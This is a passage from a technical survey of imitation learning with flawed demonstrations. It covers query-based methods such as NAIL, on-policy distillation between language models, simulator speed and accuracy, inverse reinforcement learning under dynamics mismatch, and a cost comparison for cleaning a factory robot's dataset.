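NAIL's guarantee is better than the offline one only in the last row. The comparison is a little unfair to NAIL, because its guarantee also covers demonstrators who deliberately vary their actions, while the other two columns assume a consistent demonstrator. But a polynomial guarantee instead of an exponential one doesn't by itself mean fewer runs on a task of moderate length. The large, reliable reduction in runs comes from combining queries with a consistent demonstrator. Foster and colleagues showed that when the data is clean, however, queries don't reduce the number of runs needed in the worst case.

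Each round requires an answer at every step, so 1,900 rounds of 100 steps mean 190,000 answers. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) reduces this number with an algorithm that models the demonstrator's answers and asks only when the gap between the two most likely answers is small compared with the model's uncertainty. On Cartpole, a small task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm did as well as a learner that always asked, with far fewer queries. The demonstrator needs to be clear about the right action only in states that the faultless policy would visit. Sekhari and colleagues had also already found an exponential gap between noisy recordings and queries, in a more restricted setting.

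### Experiments with language models

Human demonstrators rarely have time to answer 190,000 questions, but a language model can easily do so. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own text and a teacher model gives feedback on each token (a word or part of a word). The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents this approach as a way to avoid compounding error, which is especially serious in long texts.

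A neural network can represent far too many policies to weight them one by one. Sriraman and colleagues therefore tested simplified versions of NAIL that use gradient descent. The student in these versions always writes its most probable token, whereas standard on-policy distillation samples tokens at random from the student's probabilities. Both methods have two variants:

- **Forward:** the teacher supplies a token at each position, and the student learns to predict it.
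- **Reverse:** the student proposes a token, and the update favours tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability.

In the first experiment, a small model added 31 digits modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. At each step, the noisy teacher had a 20% chance of writing a random digit, which was still right one time in seven. After its first wrong total, it wrote random digits until the end.

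Both variants of NAIL reached perfect accuracy with this teacher. BC and both variants of standard on-policy distillation had learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Only about 8,800 of the 3 million recordings available to BC (0.29%) were free of mistakes, while the teacher had needed about 160,000 clean examples to reach perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no mistakes, BC learned fastest.

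Querying alone was not enough, because the teacher also answered at random whenever the student's text already contained a wrong total. A student that has learned to copy the noisy teacher makes mistakes at the teacher's rate if it samples its tokens, so the answers it gets at late steps are as useless as the late steps of the recordings. If it always writes its most probable token instead, it can get the first total right, then receive useful answers about the second, and so on. A little randomness in the student's choice of tokens did no harm, but a lot slowed or prevented learning.

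The experiment deliberately uses a pessimistic model of the teacher, in which one mistake makes everything after it worthless. The comparison also leaves out offline methods that correct for the noise, such as the one in the theorem. BC fitted the noisy recordings without any such correction.

The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The student, a model with 270 million parameters, solved 9% of the problems before training, and the one-billion-parameter teacher solved 60%. To make the teacher noisy, Sriraman and colleagues raised its temperature from 1 to 4, which made unlikely tokens more probable. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and much of its text became gibberish.

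With the noisy teacher, BC and standard on-policy distillation ended at 0%, below the untrained student's 9%. According to the main text, only the reverse variant of NAIL made progress, but an appendix reports that both variants improved on the untrained student. With the teacher at temperature 1, all the methods that used queries did much better than BC, and the forward variants reached about 40%.

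This teacher was more informative than its accuracy suggests. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities but doesn't change their order, so the teacher's most probable token stays the same. The reverse variant uses these probabilities directly. A human demonstrator can only give an answer, as in the forward variant, and the paper's two accounts conflict for that variant.

### When the learner has already gone wrong

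The theory assumes that the demonstrator's answers are equally reliable in every state. When the demonstrator is a language model teaching a student model, there is evidence that its answers get worse after the student makes a mistake. *Correcting or Continuing? (2026)* finds that when the student's text already contains an error, on-policy distillation brings the student closer to the teacher without making the student more accurate. The teacher continues from the mistake instead of correcting it, and the training can reinforce the error.

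*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) counted a teacher's feedback as wrong when it favoured tokens in a wrong answer or discouraged tokens in a right one. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters, the feedback was wrong 30.6% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes the increase to the growing difference between what the student and the teacher would write. The measure may exaggerate how often the feedback is wrong, since a wrong answer can contain many correct steps that deserve encouragement. But the result suggests that a stronger demonstrator isn't necessarily a better one to query.

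Queries don't fix a repeated mistake either. In one test in *ErrOPD* (2026), the teacher wrote the same invented ID as the seventh item of a list in 18.5% of its samples. Forward training raised the probability that the student would start writing this ID from almost zero to about 2%, while reverse training slightly lowered it. NAIL treats such a mistake as noise only if the mistake is known in advance, and NAILGUN does so only if the mistake is less common than the right answer.

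### Tasks where mistakes can be corrected

The exponential bound describes tasks in which one mistake ruins the rest of the run. Driving in the lane is different, because the good driver knows how to get back to the centre. Suppose this driver takes the wrong action at 20% of decisions, steering when the car is in the centre or holding when it is at the edge or on the verge. On a long drive, the car spends 64% of its time in the centre, 29% at the edge and 7% on the verge. These shares are the same after 1,000 decisions as after 100.

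A faultless driver would be in the centre 83% of the time. To see the centre equally often, the learner needs only about 1.3 times as many noisy recordings as clean ones, however long the drive, whereas the general formula gives a factor of 7.7 billion for 100 steps. The lapses also provide examples of recovery. In ten runs of 100 decisions each, the driver makes about 70 decisions on the verge and steers back in four fifths of them, so a clone that takes the most frequent action in each state learns the right response in all three.

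Sriraman and colleagues saw a similar effect in their addition task, where a small amount of noise sometimes helped BC. They suggest that the noise exposed the model to unusual states, though more noise or longer sums removed the advantage.

Software development is another long task in which many mistakes can be undone. Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* describes a way to collect the missing examples of recovery. A student model starts fixing a bug, and an expert model takes over either at a random point or when the student gets off track. The method discards runs whose final code fails the tests. Unlike in NAIL, the expert's actions are carried out, so the data show how to get from the student's mistakes to a working solution. The tests also give information about success that a learner with only a simulator doesn't have.

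For a given dataset, the rate of mistakes that nobody recovers from is therefore more informative than the rate of all mistakes. If 5% of decisions are lapses but only one lapse in ten is irreversible, the factor for 100 steps falls from 187 to roughly 1.7. One can estimate the rate of unrecovered mistakes from the inspected sample by checking, at a few points in the task, what share of runs are in a state that a good run might pass through. If the share levels off, the recordings probably cover the late steps well enough for BC. If it keeps falling, the share at the last step times the number of recordings gives the number that show what to do at the end. With 2,000 recordings and 0.5% still on track, that is only about ten, and the demonstrator's time is best spent answering questions about those late steps.

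## What a simulator costs and when to pay for it

Querying a demonstrator takes that person's time, while using a simulator mainly takes engineers' time. The engineers have to build the simulator and check it against the real task, run the training steps, repeat the training until the method works, and deal with errors caused by differences between the simulator and reality.

### Running the steps

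In the tests described earlier, RIL-Co used 20 million practice steps. A physical robot that makes 20 decisions a second would need about 11.6 days of continuous running to take that many, not counting resets and repairs. Simulators shorten the wait by running many copies of the robot in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) reports speeds for simulated space tasks, and *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports them for two robot-arm tasks on eight GPUs.

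| Task | Steps per second | Time for 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| physical robot | 20 | 11.6 days |
| space robotics, slowest case | 40 | 5.8 days |
| space robotics, most movement and handling tasks | 15,000 | 22 minutes |
| space robotics, landing | 100,000 | 3 minutes |
| arm lifting an object, eight GPUs | 900,000 | 22 seconds |
| arm opening a drawer, eight GPUs | 1.6 million | 13 seconds |

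The last two rows include the time for learning, while the space figures cover simulation only. The table also treats every step as one decision, which isn't always right. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) timed seven simulators on one GPU with physics steps of 0.01 seconds. At 20 decisions a second, each decision takes five of these steps, so 20 million decisions take 100 million. For a robot arm, the six simulators that support one ran between 135,000 and 11.1 million steps a second, so the whole practice would take between 9 seconds and 12 minutes. For a stack of 27 falling cubes, the slowest simulator ran at only about 30 steps a second. At that speed, the practice would take over a month, longer than on the physical robot.

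Cameras and fluids also slow simulation down. In Isaac Lab, rendering usually takes longer than the physics, and the most realistic camera ran out of memory with more than 48 copies on one GPU. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a paper on a simulator for surgical robots, reports that training was hardly slower than simulation alone for most of the heavier tasks, such as those with fluids, so speeding up the learning computation would save little time on them.

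Fast simulation helps only if the learning method can use many steps at once. RIL-Co updates its networks after every 640 steps, so 20 million steps take 31,250 rounds. If each round's updates take half a second, the updates alone take 4.3 hours, however fast the simulator is. The drawer task used 16,384 copies of the robot, and a single step in each would supply enough data for 25 rounds. Larger rounds would mean fewer updates, and the published results might not carry over.

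### Building the simulator and checking it

Models of common robots already exist, so most of the work of building a simulator goes into modelling the objects, cameras and delays of the particular workplace. Where a run can start also matters. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes ordinary access, where every run begins at the task's usual start, from a generative model, which accepts any state and action and returns a next state. The replay check for recording errors needs something close to a generative model, plus a log that stores the full state, including speeds and the positions of all objects.

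Zhang and colleagues checked seven simulators against a physical experiment. They rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They did this 16 times in reality and 16 times in each simulator, using measured masses and friction. Then they matched simulated cubes to real ones and averaged the distances between them. For six simulators, the average was between 2.5 and 5.4 cm, or roughly one to three cube widths. For the seventh, it was 212 cm, because friction failed to stop the cubes.

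The two simulators closest to reality in the collision test, ManiSkill and MuJoCo Playground, were also the slowest at simulating the robot arm. One test doesn't establish a general trade-off between speed and accuracy, but it is a reason not to choose a simulator by speed alone. An error of a few centimetres would matter for a robot that inserts plugs, though perhaps not for one that pushes boxes.

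Repeating the same simulation can also give different results. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, copies with identical starting conditions ended more than 4 cm apart on average, because small rounding differences grow when objects collide. Replaying whole recorded runs is therefore a poor test of the log in tasks with many contacts. Replaying one decision at a time is safer, since the differences have little time to grow. Replaying some trusted decisions first is still useful for finding out how large a discrepancy is normal.

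### Tuning

Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (Kim, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as unstable and very sensitive to their settings. Trying ten settings with five random seeds each takes 50 training runs. At 20 million steps per run, that is a billion steps, which would take 19 hours in a simulator running 15,000 steps a second and 579 days on a physical robot.

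Choosing among the ten settings also takes work, because the learner has no true reward to rank them by. Someone has to watch the policies or test them on the real task, and even 20 tests per setting add up to 200 runs.

Li, Zhou and Zhang varied the network sizes in MB-AIL, their model-based adversarial method. On the simulated walker, halving the width of the reward network lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, but shrinking the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered it to 705. A team with little time should therefore tune the policy network first.

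Kim and colleagues avoided the adversarial loop. Their demonstration, a front flip by a bicycle robot, broke the robot's safety limits and made its parts collide. They trained a policy in simulation to follow this motion as closely as the limits allowed, recorded the result, and used the recording as the next demonstration. After repeated rounds, the policy performed the flip on the real robot. During training they randomly varied mass, friction, motor strength and delays so that the policy wouldn't depend on their exact values.

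In this case, the simulator corrected a bad demonstration because the fault was physical and the simulator models the physics. But Kim and colleagues themselves wrote the reward for following the motion, along with penalties and safety limits. They also knew that the robot was supposed to flip. The method wouldn't detect that an operator had put a part on the wrong tray, since that motion is physically feasible.

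### How a wrong simulator changes the inferred reward

Suppose a simulator of the lane leaves out the road's slope. On the real road, the good driver spends 17% of a long drive at the edge because the car drifts there. In the flat simulator, a car that holds in the centre never leaves it. If IRL matches the time spent in each state, the learner has to reach the edge on purpose, so when it is in the centre, it steers out 20% of the time. IRL then infers a reward as if the driver wanted to visit the edge. On the real road, the learner both steers and drifts to the edge, so it spends 26% of its time there instead of 17%.

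If the simulated car instead drifts too often, say 40% of the time, a learner that stays off the grass spends at least 29% of its time at the edge. It can't match the data, so the reward weights keep growing without settling. A clone has neither problem, because its data come from the real road.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied the related case in which the demonstrator and the learner use different machines. They measure the mismatch d by adding up the absolute differences between the two machines' next-state probabilities, for the state and action where this sum is largest. Compared with a learner that gets demonstrations from its own machine, the loss of return is at most

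$$\gamma\,R_{\max}\,H^2\,d$$

where γ is the discount factor, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and R_max the largest reward in absolute value.

They also give a small example in which a robot makes one choice at the start. The good action leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the bad action leads to one with a reward of −1. The good action fails 10% of the time on the demonstrator's machine and ends in the bad state, but it never fails on the learner's machine. Because 10% of the demonstrations ended in the bad state, the IRL learner chooses the bad action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, its return falls from 99 to 79. A clone would lose nothing, because the demonstrator always chose the good action.

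Viano and colleagues describe their bound as tight, but the example only partly supports this. The example's loss is proportional to d, as in the bound, but it grows with H rather than H². Suppose H is 100, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a loss of 10 is acceptable. Under the bound, the simulator's drift probability in the lane must be accurate to within 0.05 percentage points, which would take about 2.5 million recorded decisions to estimate. If the loss grows as it does in the example, accuracy to within 5 percentage points is enough, and that takes 250 decisions. The bound also leaves out the further loss when a policy trained in a simulator moves to the real machine.

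Viano and colleagues propose training the learner against an opponent that, with a small probability at each step, takes control and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the bad endings, so the learner always chooses the good action and the loss disappears. In tests on small grid worlds, plain IRL got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed closer to the ideal. The robust version did slightly worse than plain IRL in some cases with little noise on the demonstrator's side. The main comparison uses the best opponent strength for each case, which someone without the true reward would have to estimate.

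The same idea might help with execution errors, since a demonstrator who lapses 10% of the time resembles a careful one using an unreliable machine. Viano and colleagues didn't test this.

### Learning the simulator from the recordings

Someone who can't build a simulator can train a model to predict the next state from the recorded transitions, and the learner can then practise in that model. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes two difficulties with this approach. A policy may exploit the model's errors, for example by driving through a gap that exists only in the model. When the reward and the model are both unknown, a demonstrator may have chosen an action because its outcome was valuable or because they wrongly expected a better one.

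One offline IRL method trains the reward and the dynamics model together. The model has to fit the recorded transitions, but where there are no recordings it is made as unfavourable to the learner as possible, which keeps the learner close to what the demonstrators did. In the reported experiments on simulated robots, the method did better than earlier offline IRL methods. Its guarantee is weak, however, because errors in the model add a loss proportional to the square of the horizon H, while errors in the policy add one proportional to H. Staying close to the data also doesn't protect against bad demonstrations, because they are part of the data.

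A reward inferred on one machine may not work on another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on the finding that a reward can transfer when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its method selects which dynamics to record next, and it needed significantly fewer demonstrations in the paper's experiments. For a company that plans to change its robots, a few demonstrations on a different machine may therefore be more useful than many on the old one.

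### Methods that need fewer steps

MB-AIL plans with a learned model, so it can learn more from each step. Li, Zhou and Zhang compared it with OPT-AIL, an adversarial method without such a model. The last two columns of the table show how long the steps would take on a physical robot making 20 decisions a second.

| Robot | OPT-AIL steps | MB-AIL steps | OPT-AIL time | MB-AIL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
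| Hopper | 210,000 | 60,000 | 2.9 hours | 50 minutes |
| Walker2d | 320,000 | 120,000 | 4.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Humanoid | 220,000 | 90,000 | 3.1 hours | 1.3 hours |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the two methods ended with similar returns. On Humanoid, OPT-AIL reached a return of 2,014 compared with 5,816 for MB-AIL, so the step counts there are not for equally good policies.

With so few steps, practising on the physical robot becomes realistic, which avoids building a simulator and removes the mismatch between simulator and robot. But these results come from simulated robots with 64 clean demonstrations each, so they don't show how many steps the methods need when some demonstrations are bad. An hour of falling over would also damage a real humanoid.

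Two other approaches use the demonstrations to shorten practice. Hybrid IRL trains the policy on recorded transitions along with its own, so that it spends less time exploring useless behaviour. The second approach starts practice runs from recorded states. If the simulator can't be set to a chosen state, a cloned policy can run first to get the learner there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this and found no visible benefit on Humanoid, where the clone was poor. With bad demonstrations, the learner in both approaches also spends part of its practice on states that only bad operators visited.

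### Where transitions are cheap

In a video game, the game itself is the simulator, so its transitions are exact and take little compute. Text generation is similar, because the next state is the old text plus one token. Each step still requires running a language model, though, and the transitions are no longer exact once the model interacts with a user or an outside program. In these domains, the learner usually has an adequate simulator but lacks information about which demonstrations are good.

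Simulators for robots that handle objects are approximate wherever things touch, slip or bend. A driving simulator can model the car itself quite well, but it also has to predict how other drivers react. If simulated drivers always brake for the learner, it may learn to cut in front of them.

In medicine, a learner can't try out treatments on patients. It has only the records, or a model trained on them, and that model is least reliable for treatments that doctors seldom chose. A surgical simulator such as the one in CRESSim-Neo can help with handling instruments and suction, but it doesn't show whether the operation was the right treatment.

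### What else the money could buy

The alternatives are to inspect the demonstrations and discard bad ones, record new ones, check a small reference set, or query the demonstrator. For a clone that samples its actions, a rough formula helps to compare them:

$$\text{shortfall} \approx \frac{A}{N} + \delta\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}})$$

The first term is the error from having only N demonstrations, with A estimated from the learning curve. The second is the loss from the bad share δ. Suppose the first term is 3 with 1,000 runs, and 20% of the runs are bad and score 60 below the good ones. The shortfall is 3 + 0.2 × 60 = 15. Doubling the dataset with the same operators lowers it to 13.5. Discarding the 200 bad runs lowers it to 3.75, even though only 800 runs remain.

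Whether to inspect old runs or record new ones depends on how long each takes and on the fraction δ of old runs that are bad. Checking all N old runs leaves (1 − δ)N good ones. If checking a run takes a quarter of the time needed to record one, inspection takes less time per good run as long as less than 75% of the old runs are bad. New recordings also need checking, unless the cause of the bad runs is gone.

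For very large datasets, collecting a small reference set of good runs is more practical than inspecting every run. If a quarter of the runs are bad, a reviewer has to watch about 67 to find 50 good ones. At a minute each, that takes just over an hour, compared with 1,667 hours for watching 100,000 runs. The methods that use a reference set make mistakes, so they are worth using only when inspecting every run is impractical.

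Querying a demonstrator about every step takes a long time. The 190,000 answers in the earlier example would take 264 hours at five seconds each. Asking only about situations in which the recordings are few or contradictory takes much less time.

### A decision table

The table applies once an inspection has identified the main fault. T marks an entry supported by a proof or calculation, E one supported by an experiment, and J one supported only by judgement. The horizon matters most for lapses that nobody can recover from, so for those the table gives the horizon as the average number of such lapses per run.

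| Fault | Bad share | Horizon | Recordings only | With a simulator | With demonstrator queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random recording errors | up to 20% of pairs | any | robust BC (E) | replay to find errors (J) | not worth the time (J) |
| same recording error in one state | most actions there | any | correct by physical rules (J) | replay, or match occupancy (T) | ask about that state (J) |
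| varied bad runs | under half | any | inspect and discard (J) | RIL-Co if inspection is too costly (E) | ask for checks of doubtful runs (J) |
| varied bad runs | over half | any | checked good runs, then Ambient Diffusion Policy (E) | LEOS-IL if names are known (E) | a few checked pairs (E) |
| one shared wrong goal | half or more | any | impossible without outside information (T) | equally impossible (T) | a few reliable answers (T) |
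| lapses with recovery | right action still most frequent | any | BC with the most frequent action (T) | only for unrecorded states (J) | rarely needed (J) |
| lapses without recovery | any | up to one lapse per run | BC corrected for known noise, about three times the data (T) | no saving in the worst case (T) | optional (J) |
| lapses without recovery | any | many lapses per run | exponentially many recordings (T) | still exponentially many (T) | NAIL or NAILGUN (T) |

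The experimental entries are weaker than they may look, because most come from small or simulated tasks, and often from the team that invented the method. The theoretical entries depend on assumptions, such as that the demonstrator always means to take the same action in the same state.

Even when all the demonstrations are good, a simulator can be worth using if there are few of them or the learner can't reproduce what the demonstrator does. The best way to find out whether one is needed is to clean the data and train a clone first, since the clone may already be good enough.

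### A worked case

Suppose a factory has 1,200 recordings of a robot arm putting parts on trays. Each run lasts 10 seconds and contains 200 decisions, but takes a minute to record because someone has to reset the parts. Suppose also that a reviewer or operator costs $40 an hour, the robot $60 an hour when it is away from production, and an engineer $100 an hour.

A reviewer watches 100 random runs at 30 seconds each, which costs $33. The reviewer finds 25 bad runs, 20 in which the operator put the part neatly on the wrong tray and five in which the part fell. The interval for the bad share is 18% to 34%. All 20 wrong-tray runs come from two operators who had learned an old procedure. A sampling clone trained on all the runs would use the wrong tray about a fifth of the time, and so would plain IRL in a perfect simulator. Dropping a part is irreversible, but it happens in only one run out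 of 20, so the recordings still cover the last steps well.

| Option | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| watch the other 1,100 runs | 9.2 hours of a reviewer | $367 |
| record 900 new runs | 15 hours of an operator and the robot | $1,500 |
| weight runs using the 100 checked ones | 16 hours of an engineer | $1,600 |
| label 100 of the clone's own runs | 1.7 hours of recording, 16.7 hours of labelling | $833 |
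| build a simulator and tune an adversarial method | eight weeks of an engineer | $32,000 |

Watching the remaining demonstrations is the cheapest option, and it also lets the factory remove the main fault, the wrong-tray demonstrations. Labelling the clone's runs would leave those demonstrations in the dataset. The factory therefore inspects every demonstration, keeps the good ones, about 900, and trains a clone on them.

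It then tests the clone 100 times on the robot for $167. Suppose 93 tests succeed, and five of the seven failures begin when the part slips in the gripper, which few recordings show. An operator can stage this slip and record 60 recoveries in an hour for $100. The whole repair then costs $667, excluding the ordinary work of training the clone.

For the price of the simulator, the factory could record 19,200 new runs, 16 times its original dataset. If a suitable simulator already existed and needed only two weeks of tuning, the $8,000 for tuning would still pay for 4,800 runs. A simulator would become attractive if it served many tasks, if the failures were too varied or too dangerous to stage, or if a single demonstration took an hour. At an hour each, 900 new runs would cost $90,000, nearly three times the price of the simulator. Even then, the factory should inspect the old runs first.

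### Checks after training

To test how well a method handles bad demonstrations, the factory could train on its 900 good runs together with 0, 100, 200 and 300 of the runs it rejected, and try each policy on the real task. If success falls in proportion to the share of bad runs, the method is imitating them along with the good ones. If the method relies on most runs being good, success should stay level and then fall steeply as the bad share nears one half. A supposedly robust method isn't worth the extra work if its success rate falls as fast as plain BC's. Real rejected runs are better for this test than artificial noise.

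The learning curve described earlier can level off because of bad data or because the learner can't represent the task. You can tell which by plotting the curve again using only checked runs. If the new curve levels off higher, the unchecked data still contain harmful runs. If both level off at the same height, more cleaning won't help.

Comparing the BC and IRL policies on recorded states can reveal an error in the simulator. In the flat-road example, the clone always holds when it is in the centre, while the IRL policy steers away a fifth of the time. Disagreement in a state with many consistent recordings, as here, suggests that the simulator is wrong. Disagreement is expected in states with few recordings, because the IRL policy practised there and the clone had little to copy. Agreement proves little, since both policies may have learned the same mistake, such as using the wrong tray.

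If IRL produces a usable reward, one can test it on runs that a reviewer has already judged. With 75 good runs and 25 bad ones, there are 1,875 pairs of one good run and one bad run, and the good run should score higher in nearly all of them. If it scores higher in only about half the pairs, the reward doesn't separate good from bad. It also helps to look at which states have the highest reward and to let the policy run for longer than usual, in case it has learned to wait at the charger. The pairwise comparison doesn't suit GAIL, because its classifier outputs values close to one half for everything if training succeeds.

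Rare states need separate tests. If a situation occurs in one run out of 500, it takes about 1,500 ordinary tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Starting the policy in that situation is quicker, for example with the part already slipping or the car already on the verge. A simulator makes such tests easy to run, but where contact or friction decides the outcome, some of them should take place on the real machine.
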